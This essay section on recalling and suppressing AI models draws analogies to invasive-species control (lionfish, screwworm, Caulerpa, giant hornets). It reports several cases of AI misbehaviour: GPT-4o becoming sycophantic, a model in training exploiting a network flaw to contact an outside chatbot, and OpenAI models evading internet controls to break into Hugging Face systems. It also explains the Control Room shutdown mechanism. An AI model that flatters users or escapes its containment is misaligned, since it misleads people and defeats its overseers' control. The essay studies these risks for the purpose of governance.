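The speed of the suspension was part of the problem. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review notes that a secret letter, sent without warning, had in effect withdrawn a technology worldwide, although it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers someone abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the rules did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials who can switch off a model in an evening need less evidence and patience than officials planning a ten-year trapping campaign. In this case they could also reverse the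 decision fairly easily, since the model was restored intact.

Some critics expected the controls to fail. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who compared the order to American attempts to restrict exports of encryption software in the 1990s. The comparison would suit an open-weight model, which users can copy and share as they could encryption software, but Fable 5's users had no copy of the model to share.

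### Rolling back an update to GPT-4o

A developer can also recall a version of a hosted model by replacing it with an earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the one that had limited flattery.

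OpenAI started releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, staff quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back before paying users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, which put the number of active users at 500 million.

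The rollback took longer than the Fable 5 shutdown, probably because OpenAI had to keep the service running while it swapped versions, which is harder than refusing every request. OpenAI also needed an earlier version it was willing to restore, which a developer may not have if a flaw has been present since the first release.

OpenAI took longer to find the flaw than to remove it. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and a small trial group liked the update. OpenAI released the update and reversed that decision only after two days of complaints and monitoring. A model with a less noticeable flaw could have stayed in use for months.

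Some users may have preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o, just as others later fought to keep the model itself, but none of them had a copy they could run themselves. If the model had been open-weight, OpenAI could have published the older version and asked people to switch back, but those who liked the update could have ignored the request.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a much faster way to stop work on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A job here is work that uses a model, such as a training run or a test.

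The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026) explains how the system works. Each job has an identification number and must request permission each time it needs more output from the model. To stop a job, staff or an automatic monitor send its number to Control Room. At the job's next request, the software that runs the model checks the number and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every one afresh. If Control Room breaks down or is tampered with, the software refuses all such requests until the system is working again.

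The 35-second stopping time applies to Control Room, which covers research. OpenAI has separate emergency arrangements for its public services, so the figure doesn't show how fast it could recall ChatGPT. The 35 seconds also start only once someone has decided to act. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that a monitor noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later. The job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. If most of that time was spent deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved very little time.

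Even so, refusing permission by default solves a problem with poison bait and takedown notices, which have no effect on any mouse or copy they miss. A job that loses contact with Control Room stops. A developer could in principle use the same design for a public service, so that a machine nobody remembered to switch off would stop by itself. The design would not work against someone who had a copy of the weights and could run them with ordinary software.

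### Copies on partners' clouds

Companies other than the developer often have a hosted model on their machines. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable 5 both through Bedrock and through a platform that Anthropic runs on AWS (AWS, 2026). Google Cloud and Microsoft also offered it, and Microsoft used it in the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Bedrock keeps customers' data within AWS's infrastructure, which suggests that the model runs there but doesn't show whether AWS's staff could copy the weights.

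The number of locations hosting a model can also grow quickly. According to Classmethod, Bedrock listed the model in two regions, Virginia and Sweden, the day after its launch, and in five regions on 1 July, including Ireland and Japan. A foreign government that wanted to keep the model running might try to stop a data centre on its territory from complying with a recall. That seems unlikely while American companies own the data centres, but the risk would be greater if a developer licensed its weights to foreign firms.

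These copies are more like animals on loan to another zoo than escaped animals, because the developer knows who has them and has a contract with each holder. If Anthropic and its three cloud partners each had an independent 99% chance of carrying out a recall order properly, the chance that all four did so would be about 96%. With 1,000 such holders, it would be close to zero.

The June suspension is the best evidence that partners will cooperate, although it tested American companies under an American order. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check whether a provider might keep routing their requests to a suspended model, but its advice did not report any cases of this happening. Resellers such as Vercel's AI Gateway, the subject of Zheng's announcement, are a smaller worry because they pass requests to other companies' servers and lose access when those servers stop accepting them.

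### Stolen weights

A stolen model is like an animal that has escaped from captivity. Britain's wild coypus descended from animals that got out of fur farms, and closing the farms would not have removed them. Similarly, if a developer shut down its service after a theft, its customers could no longer use the model, but the thief still could. If the thief then posted the file publicly, the developer would face the same problem Meta did with LLaMA.

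A thief could also get a more dangerous product than customers had. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, and much of the difference between them lay in classifiers that ran separately from it. Someone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would not have to run those classifiers. The model was also trained to refuse some dangerous requests, but people have cheaply removed that kind of safeguard from open-weight models.

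There is little public evidence that such thefts happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. The closest precedent is the LLaMA leak of 2023, but Meta had already sent that model to outside researchers, so nobody had to break into its servers. The Chinese access that worried officials in June 2026 appears to have involved using the service, not having the file.

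This lack of cases is only moderately reassuring. A spy agency that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice, because copying the weights leaves the original file in place. Stolen copies are also no easier to find than private copies of an open-weight model.

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems, according to 日本時事新聞. As far as anyone has reported, the models did not copy their own weights to other people's computers, so OpenAI could still stop them by stopping its own machines. That would not have been enough if they had copied their weights out first.

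### Training on a model's outputs

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the developer's servers, by sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. This method, called distillation, is less like an escape than theft is, and more like pollen drifting from a fenced field, where the plants stay in place but some of their traits appear outside.

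In 2023 Stanford researchers distilled an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, by training their own model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples it had generated. The examples cost them less than $500. OpenAI shut text-davinci-003 down in January 2024, but the examples remained available for anyone to train on. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of exchanges does not show how much they improved the developers' models.

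It is less certain how much of an ability can be copied this way. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style, but closed little of the gap in ability with ChatGPT on subjects their examples didn't cover. But in January 2025 DeepSeek greatly improved several small models' mathematical reasoning by training them on about 800,000 examples, most written by its R1 model. DeepSeek could train them on R1's full reasoning, whereas most developers of closed models now hide their models' full reasoning from users.

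Shutting down a model stops competitors from collecting more answers, but they keep the ones they have. Fable 5 was available for only three days before its suspension, which limited what anyone could collect, though automated accounts can send many questions in that time. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' prompts and answers for 30 days, partly because some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. OpenAI looks for distillation by comparing activity across accounts. A developer could use these records to identify who had been copying a model before its recall, but they would not give it any power over the copy.

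A distilled model also has its own weights, unless its maker started from the original's, so comparing weights would not reveal the connection. For someone trying to end a dangerous ability, a distilled model poses much the same problem as one that a rival developed independently. If the recall is about a flaw in one model, a distilled model matters only if it learned the same flaw.

### Defenders who lose a tool

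Even a successful recall of a hosted model takes it away from people who use it for protection. Security teams may depend on a model that attackers could misuse, much as the flycatchers had come to depend on tamarisk.

Mythos 5 and its predecessor were built around such users, and Axios reported that the suspension had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Moussouris argued that defenders need this kind of help from every AI model to keep up with attackers. The damage from 19 days without the models is hard to estimate. Opus 4.8 and competing models stayed available, and if Anthropic is right that they could do everything in Amazon's report, the loss was small for routine work. It was probably greater for the difficult work that only Mythos 5 could do.

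A recall of a hosted model can exempt selected users. The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American organisations four days before it lifted the controls, while foreign defenders had to wait. Officials took two weeks to approve the list of organisations, and agreeing on it beforehand might have avoided most of the time those organisations spent without access. Nobody can make such exceptions for an open-weight model, because defenders who keep copies can pass them to anyone, and the copies will work just as well.

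### Why holders matter more than users

One company and its partners shut off Fable 5 in an evening, even though hundreds of millions of people could use it. Microsoft could not recall WizardLM-2, which had been available for only about a day to a far smaller audience. Fable 5 could be recalled because its users, unlike WizardLM-2's, did not hold the weights.

Even when few parties hold the weights, the number of users affects a recall. More users means more businesses to warn, more people who may protest and more accounts among which someone distilling the model can go unnoticed. These problems can make a developer hesitate, as OpenAI did over retiring GPT-4o, but the developer can still recall the model. It could lose that ability if fifty strangers had the weights on their own disks, even if nobody else had ever used the model.

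## Suppression when full removal is out of reach

Once thousands of strangers hold a model's weights, nobody can expect to end its use, but a government or developer may still be able to reduce it. Ecologists likewise settle for reducing the populations of most widespread invasive species. Suppression can work nearly as well as eradication or achieve almost nothing, depending on how much harm the remaining animals cause.

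### Functional eradication

In 2021 the ecologists Stephanie Green and Edwin Grosholz recommended a form of suppression they call functional eradication. In the places that matter most, managers keep a species below the density at which it does unacceptable harm. The Ecological Society of America's *Limiting invasive species may be a better goal than eliminating them* (2021) gives Green's reasoning that money not spent on hopeless attempts at full removal can protect more places.

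Functional eradication needs a target number, because managers who aim only for "fewer" animals can't tell when they have done enough. Green and Grosholz surveyed 232 managers and specialists in Canada and the United States. Grosholz, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Eradication failure and the use functional eradication for managing aquatic invasive species*, report that most faced invasions too large for their resources and had no target for suppression, although most had the data to set one.

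Lionfish, predators from the Indian and Pacific Oceans, now eat native fish on Caribbean reefs. *Linking removal targets to the ecological effects of invaders* (2014) predicted the threshold number of lionfish above which each reef's native fish would decline, then tested the predictions. On every reef above its threshold, the total weight of small native fish fell by more than half. Keeping lionfish below the threshold protected native fish about as well as eradicating the lionfish. The threshold varied widely between reefs, partly because some had more prey to begin with, so managers would have to work it out for each one.

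Suppression can also backfire. In 2009 Grosholz's team began trapping European green crabs in Seadrift Lagoon, California, with nearly 100 traps a day for several weeks each summer. The population fell for five years, but after the team had removed about 90% of the crabs, it grew 30-fold, according to UC Davis' *When ‘Eradicated’ Species Bounce Back with a Vengeance*. Adult green crabs eat young ones, and too few adults were left to keep the young in check. The new crabs came from within the lagoon, since catches in other bays did not rise and the lagoon's crabs were genetically distinct. The team now aims to keep the crabs at a small fraction of their original number, and relies on volunteers for much of the trapping.

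### How damage depends on density

Yokomizo, Possingham and colleagues (2009), in *Managing the impact of invasive species*, call the relationship between a species' density and the cost of its damage the density–impact curve. They compared four shapes, all produced by one formula:

damage = M × [L(x) − L(0)] ÷ [L(1) − L(0)], where L(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(x − u)/b))

Here x is the population as a share of the most the environment can support, and M is the damage at that maximum. The value of u sets where the curve rises most steeply, and b sets how gradual the rise is. Putting their illustrative values into the formula gives the share of the damage that remains after control:

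| Shape of curve | Half the population left | A tenth left | A hundredth left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 99% | 46% | 5% |
| S-shaped | 50% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Nearly straight | 47% | 9% | 1% |
| High threshold | 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Wild radish causes losses in Australian grain even at low densities, because buyers restrict a shipment that contains more than a small amount of its seed. A farmer who halves a heavy infestation therefore gains nothing. Paterson's curse poisons livestock, but it does little harm until it becomes common, because animals avoid it while it is scarce.

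Yokomizo and colleagues then calculated how much managers should spend to minimise the combined cost of damage and control. For a low-threshold species, it was best to spend heavily while the population was small. Once the population was large, it was sometimes best to spend nothing, if the most damage the species could do was modest. Managers who didn't know their species had a low threshold would tend to do "too little, too late", while those who misjudged a high-threshold species would waste money on control.

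Invasive predators tend to have low thresholds. Bradley, Laginhas and colleagues (2019) combined 1,258 studies from 201 papers in *Disentangling the abundance–impact relationship for invasive species*. Invaders that ate native species cut native populations by 44% on average, and did most of this harm while still scarce. Invaders that competed with native species at the same level of the food chain cut populations by 20%, and their effect on whole communities grew roughly in proportion to their numbers. Bradley and colleagues conclude that eradicating invasive animals helps native species much more than thinning out abundant invaders. The lionfish results are compatible with this, because the reefs benefited only where lionfish numbers were below the threshold.

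### The screwworm barrier

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, and its return to the United States in 2026 shows what can happen when a government cuts back on suppression. Two American entomologists, Edward Knipling and Raymond Bushland, had worked out how to suppress the fly using males sterilised by radiation. A female mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, her eggs do not hatch.

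Suppose an area has a million wild males and a million wild females, and the population would grow fivefold each generation if left alone. If planes release nine million sterile males, only one mating in ten is fertile, and the next generation is half as large. After another release of nine million, only one mating in 19 is fertile. If releases of this size continue, the number of wild males falls to about 132,000, then 9,500, then 50. But if the first release had only two million sterile males, a third of matings would be fertile and the population would grow by two-thirds. A programme that releases too few flies can therefore spend a great deal while the wild population keeps growing.

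American officials considered the screwworm fly eradicated in 1966, according to *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026), but more kept arriving from Mexico. The United States recorded 95,000 cases in 1972. The two countries formed a joint commission that year, and *A U.S.-Mexico Partnership Beat Screwworms Once. Why Are They Back?* (Dent, 2026) recounts its history. In 1976 the commission opened a plant in the Mexican state of Chiapas that could produce 500 million sterile flies a week. The United States gained screwworm-free status in 1982 and Mexico in 1991.

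The programme continued south because a narrower strip of land is cheaper to defend. The National Agricultural Library's *Extending Eradication* reports that by 1991 American officials had chosen the Darién Gap, between the Panama Canal and Colombia, as the most effective and economical place for a permanent barrier. A plant in Panama, which the United States and Panama fund jointly, opened in 2006 to supply the barrier with sterile flies. The fly was still common in South America, so countries to the north stayed free of it only as long as the releases kept it out.

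The programme's success made its budget easy to cut. The US Department of Agriculture reduced its screwworm funding from $27.7 million in 2011 to $20.2 million in 2012, and the United States and Mexico dissolved their commission that year. In 2013 Mexico closed the Chiapas plant, which had been producing about ten million flies a week as a backup and cost about $4 million a year. That left the continent with one plant, which can produce about 100 million flies a week.

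Screwworm cases in Panama rose from an average of 25 a year to more than 6,500 in 2023, according to *New World Screwworm Outbreak in Central America and Mexico* by APHIS, the American agency for animal and plant health. The fly then spread through Central America and reached Mexico in November 2024. Saltman (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US*, attributes the comeback to organised crime. Smugglers truck cattle north through the region without inspection, and infested animals can carry the fly past a barrier that would otherwise stop it.

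The agency confirmed the first case in Texas on 3 June 2026, in a three-week-old calf. The United States had 27 cases by the end of that month and 116 by 6 November. According to Charles (2026), in *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*, November as a whole brought more than 100 American cases, over half of the total since June, while Mexico had more than 1,500 active cases. The American outbreak is still tiny compared with that of 1972, but it is growing.

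The main shortage is of sterile flies. Dent reports that each affected Texas county needs up to four million a week until about three months after the last detection. Ten counties were affected by the end of June, so they alone could have used 40% of the Panama plant's output. At the end of November, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest as shortage of sterile flies complicates* (Davies, 2026) reported that the shortage was still hampering the response. The United States is spending $750 million on a plant in Texas that will make 300 million flies a week. In July it was due to be finished in autumn 2027, but Charles now reports that it will open in April.

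Keeping the Chiapas plant open from 2013 to 2026 would have cost about $52 million at the old rate, or 7% of the price of the new plant. Neal Wilkins, who runs a Texas ranching organisation, believes the old plant could have stopped the outbreak before it reached northern Mexico. This is hard to know, because the plant would have had to expand production greatly and smuggled cattle would still have carried larvae past the barrier. Maxwell Scott, an entomologist who studies the fly, agrees that a Mexican plant would have helped but calls this hindsight. Even so, ranchers were saving an estimated $1.5 billion a year without screwworm, so a backup plant seems to have been worth a few million dollars a year.

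### Making an open model harder to get and run

A platform that keeps blocking uploads of a withdrawn model maintains a similar barrier. If it stops paying staff to check uploads, the model can return, since other people still have the file. Tse and colleagues accept that when an open-weight model proves unacceptably dangerous after release, the response has to shift from the developer to everyone else who distributes or runs it. They see hosting platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main parties still able to control access.

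Removing a model from Hugging Face and similar sites makes it harder to find and download. It has less effect on people who use paid hosting services, which run open-weight models on their own machines and charge by the amount of text processed. These services advertise most models by name, so a regulator could easily see which of them offered a recalled model, unless they had renamed it.

Cloud providers are harder to enlist because customers can load any file onto the computers they rent. A provider could forbid the model in its terms and investigate complaints. But to find unreported copies, it would have to search customers' private storage, and it would still miss encrypted ones.

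Closing the paid services would raise costs proportionally far more for small users than for large ones. Suppose a service charges $3 per million words, and renting a server that can run the model costs $20 an hour. Someone who wants 50 answers of 1,000 words each pays 15 cents at the service. Without it, they would pay at least $20 and have to set up the software. An operation that wants a billion words would pay $3,000 at the service, or $4,000 for a server that produces five million words an hour. These prices are invented, but small users generally save a larger share of their costs by sharing a machine, because they can't keep one busy on their own. Closing the services would therefore discourage curious or impulsive users, but would only inconvenience a business that sends spam all day.

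### What hardware the weights need

A model usually runs fast only if its weights fit in a computer's working memory. The space they take is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by the storage for each one. Users often compress weights to half a byte per parameter, at some cost in quality:

- 753 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = about 377 gigabytes
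- 27 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = about 14 gigabytes

The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so these figures are minimums. The smaller model fits on a good laptop. The larger one would nearly fill five specialised AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so in practice it needs a server that most people would have to rent. Suppression can do more against the largest models because fewer places can run them, and many of those belong to companies that would obey an order.

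This limit is weaker than it looks. Compressing the larger model to a quarter of a byte per parameter would shrink it to about 188 gigabytes, though its answers would get worse. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer for about $10,000 with 512 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model at half a byte per parameter. A patient user could even run the model from a disk. If the computer reads five gigabytes a second and has to read every weight for each word, the half-byte version would take 75 seconds per word, or over ten hours for a 500-word answer. That is too slow for spam, but someone who needed a single dangerous answer could wait overnight. Many large models use only part of their weights for each word, which would make this much faster.

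People without hardware can also buy access from someone who has it. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mostly from groups with money and expertise, but they warn that such a group can remove a model's safeguards and pass the modified model to ordinary users. A criminal with one server could also sell answers to hundreds of customers. Such sales would be easier to detect than private use, since a seller has to advertise and take payments.

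### Whether users abandon old models

Suppression would take less effort if people lost interest in old models on their own, as many do. Hardly anyone still chose GPT-4o by the time OpenAI retired it. People who download open-weight models also tend to choose recent ones. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

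The other five were older or less advanced. GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, still had millions of downloads a month in 2025, although it is far too weak to compete with current models. Many of those downloads probably come from automated software tests and university courses. Download counts can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and uses it every day counts as one download. Companies tend to leave a working model in place, so a flawed one may stay in products long after most people have forgotten it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues point out that nothing makes those companies install it.

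Criminals can keep misusing a model after it loses popularity, because it only has to be good enough for the job. The phishing tool WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, was built on GPT-J, a model that was by then two years old and well behind the leading ones.

A newer model may also be worse for misuse. Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022, about a month after version 1.5 came out. More than a year later, the Stanford researcher David Thiel still described version 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Ordinary users had several better image generators by then, but people who wanted explicit images had a reason to keep using version 1.5.

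How long an old model stays dangerous depends on what it can do. A model that can find flaws in software becomes less useful to attackers as defenders fix the flaws it can find. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent will be just as useful in ten years, since the chemistry does not change. Recalling that model may still become pointless if newer open-weight models give the same help and someone has removed their safeguards, because the danger would remain even as the old model fell out of use.

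### Harms that grow with use and harms that need one copy

For a model, the best measure of density in the curve is how much people use it, since an idle copy does no damage. Some harms grow roughly in proportion to use. If a model gives bad medical advice in one answer out of 1,000, cutting its use by 90% prevents about 90% of the bad advice. Removing the model from platforms and paid services would probably achieve much of that reduction, because people who want good advice have no reason to seek out a faulty model.

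Spam also grows with use, but a few large operations may send most of it. Taking the model away from 90% of spammers would help little if the other 10% sent nearly all the messages, and large operations can most easily afford their own servers. Authorities would do better to set a target for the amount of spam than for the number of people who have the model. Spam may also do little damage until its volume overwhelms filters and moderators. Suppression would then be worth a lot even if it only kept the volume below that point.

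The curve is different for a harm that one capable copy could cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Suppose each person who holds the model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of using it to cause a disaster. A disaster is almost certain with 10,000 holders, 63% likely with 1,000, and about 10% likely with 100. On this low-threshold curve, removing the first 9,000 holders reduces the risk less than removing the next 900.

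The outlook is better if each holder has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Cutting the number of holders from 10,000 to 1,000 then lowers the overall chance of a disaster from about 1% to 0.1%. Both calculations assume that all holders are equally dangerous, which is unlikely. If ten people account for all the risk and keep their copies, removing the other 9,990 holders does not reduce the risk. A takedown would tend to miss such people, because careful users comply and determined ones make backups. It could still stop someone who became dangerous later and had not kept a copy, provided that person could not easily find another.

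Suppression would have to last longer for a model that can help someone make a weapon than for one that gives bad medical advice. A platform that blocks a model for its medical advice can stop checking for it once hardly anyone wants to use it. With the weapons model, the platform would have to keep checking for as long as that help was hard to get elsewhere, and its staff would have to persuade managers to pay for the work each year even though nothing had happened.

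## Early measures that keep recall possible

Acting early can sometimes avoid decades of expensive suppression. Biologists can look for a new arrival while it still occupies a small area. Before releasing a species on purpose, they can also test or sterilise it. Once a popular open-weight model is released, there may be less than a day to respond, so most measures that keep recall possible have to come before release.

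### One seaweed in two places

*Caulerpa taxifolia* is a tropical seaweed kept in aquariums. A strain that tolerates cool water grew in the tanks of Monaco's Oceanographic Museum, and in 1984 an employee noticed it in the sea below the building. According to California Water Boards' *Killer Algae*, it spread from about one square metre to more than a hectare by 1989.

Biologists at the University of Nice heard about the seaweed only in 1989, from divers at the museum. *Introduction et invasion de l'algue tropicale Caulerpa taxifolia en Méditerranée nord-occidentale* (Meinesz and Hesse, 1991) describes how Meinesz and Hesse then asked diving clubs to look for it elsewhere. In 1990 divers reported it three kilometres east of Monaco, where some had been seeing it since 1987, and near Toulon, 150 kilometres to the west. Boats spread it between ports by carrying broken pieces on their anchors,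 since a piece can grow into a new plant. Scientists and officials argued about where it came from and how much harm it would do, and nobody organised its full removal while the area it covered was small.

In June 2000 divers found the same strain in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, north of San Diego, and later that year in Huntington Harbour, further up the coast. Treatment began 17 days after the first discovery, according to the *Species Regional Summary* in NEMESIS, a Smithsonian database. Divers covered each patch with a plastic sheet, weighted it with sandbags and put chlorine underneath. This also killed the native plants and animals under the sheet.

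| | Mediterranean | Southern California |
|---|---|---|
| First present | About 1984 | Probably 1996 or earlier |
| Biologists learned of it | 1989 | June 2000 |
| Area at that time | Just over 1 hectare | About 0.1 hectare at the larger of two sites |
| First organised treatment | None while the area was small | 17 days after discovery |
| Later extent | 427 hectares in 1992; about 13,000 in 2000 | 0.4 square metres at the larger site in summer 2002; none after that September |
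| Cost of full removal | Never attempted | $7–8 million |

Most of the money in California went on searching. *Eradication and Surveillance of Caulerpa taxifolia within Agua Hedionda Lagoon, Carlsbad, California* (Woodfield and Merkel, 2006) reports that work on that lagoon alone had cost $3.34 million by the end of 2005. Divers swam a metre apart along marked lines until they had covered the whole lagoon. Staff planted artificial seaweed to measure how much the divers missed. In 2005 the divers found between 48% and 66% of the small plants, though over the whole programme they found 89 of 90 patches a metre wide.

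Seven complete surveys after September 2002 found no seaweed. If each had an independent 50% chance of finding a small plant, the chance of all seven missing it was below 1%. A surviving plant would also have been growing, making it easier to find. Woodfield and Merkel themselves estimated the certainty of eradication at 97.7% under the worst search conditions and 99.9% under average ones. In July 2006, officials declared the seaweed eradicated. Their announcement, *Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication* (2006), describes this as one of only a few known eradications of an invasive marine alga.

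California succeeded even though the seaweed had probably been in the lagoon for at least four years before anyone noticed it, nearly as long as the five years that passed in Monaco. It had the advantage of a smaller infestation, a tenth of the size, in a sheltered lagoon that was much easier to search than an exposed coast. Americans had also learned from the Mediterranean invasion, and the federal government had banned imports of the strain in 1999. Because of these differences, comparing the two cases doesn't cleanly show how much speed mattered.

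Speed still matters because it limits the size of an infestation, which Pluess and colleagues found predicts success better than speed does. An infestation that grows from one square metre to a hectare in five years expands by a factor of about 6.3 a year, close to the factor of six that Zientzia.eus' *Advance the Caulerpa Taxifolia* attributes to experts in Nice. At sixfold annual growth, the 1,047 square metres at Agua Hedionda would have become nearly four hectares after two years of delay, provided the lagoon had enough suitable ground.

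The Mediterranean invasion later weakened for reasons nobody understands. On the French coast, the seaweed reached its greatest extent in 2007 and was declining by 2009, according to NEMESIS. Inaction probably did less harm than biologists had feared, but nobody in 1989 could have relied on that.

### The giant hornets of Washington State

The northern giant hornet, an Asian species that can destroy a honeybee colony in 90 minutes, reached North America in 2019. According to the Washington Invasive Species Council, a homeowner in Washington State found a large dead insect on the doormat that year and asked about it on Reddit, where users advised reporting it. State staff caught live hornets, attached tiny radio tags and followed them to nests inside alder trees. APHIS supplied the tags, which it had first used to track another invasive insect.

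The team destroyed one nest in October 2020 and three in August and September 2021. It declared the species eradicated in December 2024, after the required three years of searching without a confirmed find. In the second of those years, the state and its partners set about 1,000 traps, according to PNW Ag Network. The total cost is unclear, but Q13 FOX's *USDA allocates nearly $1 million to eradicate Asian giant hornets in Washington* reports one federal grant, which Washington shared with other states.

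Residents' reports led directly or indirectly to all four giant hornet nests, according to the Washington State Department of Agriculture. The hornets are conspicuous and frightening, and hardly anyone wants to keep them. But neighbours can't see someone running a recalled model at home, and that person may be glad to have it.

A hornet population that small might have died out on its own, and a prompt response does not always succeed. Officials in Georgia found another Asian species, the yellow-legged hornet, in 2023 and began destroying its nests. Three years later it was still spreading along the coasts of Georgia and South Carolina, according to Hansen (2026), in *Georgia and South Carolina are working to eradicate an invasive, bee-eating hornet*.

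### What a rapid response needs in advance

When the first giant hornet appeared, Washington's staff were already watching for the species as part of a programme that monitors more than 130 pests. Surveillance can also result from rules made for other purposes. In 2023 divers found a related seaweed, *Caulerpa prolifera*, in San Diego Bay because a permit to replace a dock required them to look, according to The Log's *Invasive Seaweed Discovered in San Diego Bay*.

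Someone also has to plan the response before an invasive species is found. In 2000, Californian agencies, scientists and landowners had to form a new group, the Southern California Caulerpa Action Team, to deal with an invasive seaweed. Dawson (2024) explains that regulators have since adopted the team's standards for how divers search, where they must search and when they may declare the seaweed gone. Agencies can now start work without first negotiating these points.

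Money has to be available within days. The first funds for Agua Hedionda came from a company whose power plant drew cooling water from the lagoon, but many infested places have no such company nearby. California Water Boards' *Eradication of Destructive, Invasive, Non-native Seaweed Announced* warns that some public grants go only to waters on an official list of damaged ones, and adding a new problem to the list can take years. San Diego Bay, by contrast, has received awards of $350,000 and $200,000 that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service lists under a rapid-response programme. But in 2025 Minnesota, Wisconsin and North Carolina had to interrupt work against the spongy moth after losing federal funds, according to Tri-Cities Business News.

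Staff also need the legal power to restrict how people use infested waters. Carlsbad's city council banned anchoring and fishing in part of the lagoon and kept most boats out of the worst-infested area, then relaxed the rules as searches found nothing. In San Diego Bay, port commissioners declared a local emergency in November 2023 and had extended it 18 times by early 2026, according to The Log.

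Even with all this in place, the work in San Diego Bay has been slow. The Port of San Diego reports that divers have found about 1,050 square metres of the seaweed, almost exactly the same area as at Agua Hedionda in 2000. Divers were still finding small patches in August 2025, and the seaweed can't be declared eradicated until two years pass without a find.

A rapid response to a dangerous model would need similar arrangements. Someone would have to watch for misuse and new derivatives. Platforms would need staff on duty at night and an agreement on how to identify the file and whose orders to follow. The main difference is that responders would not have the 17 days California had.

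### How long the window stays open for a model

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). That is about 4,200 downloads an hour. Suppose that only one download in 100 goes to a new independent holder, and that each holder has a 95% chance of deleting the file when asked. There would be 42 new holders an hour. After 20 minutes there would be 14, and the chance that all of them would comply would already be below half.

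Much better compliance would extend the window by only hours. If each holder had a 99.9% chance of deleting the file, the chance that all of them would delete it would fall below half at about 700 holders, a number reached after 17 hours. These compliance rates are invented, and downloads on the day of release may be well above or below the monthly average. But the result is consistent with WizardLM-2, where one day was already too long.

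An obscure model leaves much more time for a recall. A model with 30 downloads a month, a third of them by new holders, would take about six weeks to reach 14 holders. Developers and platforms might therefore be able to recall many unpopular models, though they seldom have a reason to.

For the largest models, it may be possible to prevent use for longer than it is possible to collect the files. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the eight chips recommended for running DeepSeek v3 at $256,000 or more. Few downloaders own such hardware, though anyone with enough money can rent it.

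A prepared platform could still limit the damage by stopping downloads quickly. In the first example, stopping them after one hour would leave 42 holders and about a 12% chance that all of them complied, while waiting a day would leave about 1,000 holders and almost no chance. Even if recall failed, it would be easier to suppress use of the model with 42 holders than with 1,000.

### Testing and sterilising a species before release

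Biologists who introduce a species on purpose can choose when to release it, and they quarantine it first. For example, scientists who import an insect to control a weed keep it in a secure laboratory, usually for at least one generation. They check that it is the species they wanted and remove any parasites or diseases it brought with it. They can still destroy the whole population at this stage.

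Host-range tests show what else the insect might eat. Testers begin with the weed's closest relatives and move on to more distant ones, because a specialised insect is most likely to attack plants similar to its usual food. In one common test, the insect gets a single kind of plant and must eat it or starve. A plant is probably safe outdoors if the insect starves rather than eat it. Feeding is harder to interpret, because a hungry caged insect may eat plants it would otherwise ignore.

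The results depend on what the testers decide to protect, and for the thistle weevil that was mainly crops. Feeding tests also would not have revealed the harm the tamarisk beetle did, because it caused that harm by eating the plant it was released to control.

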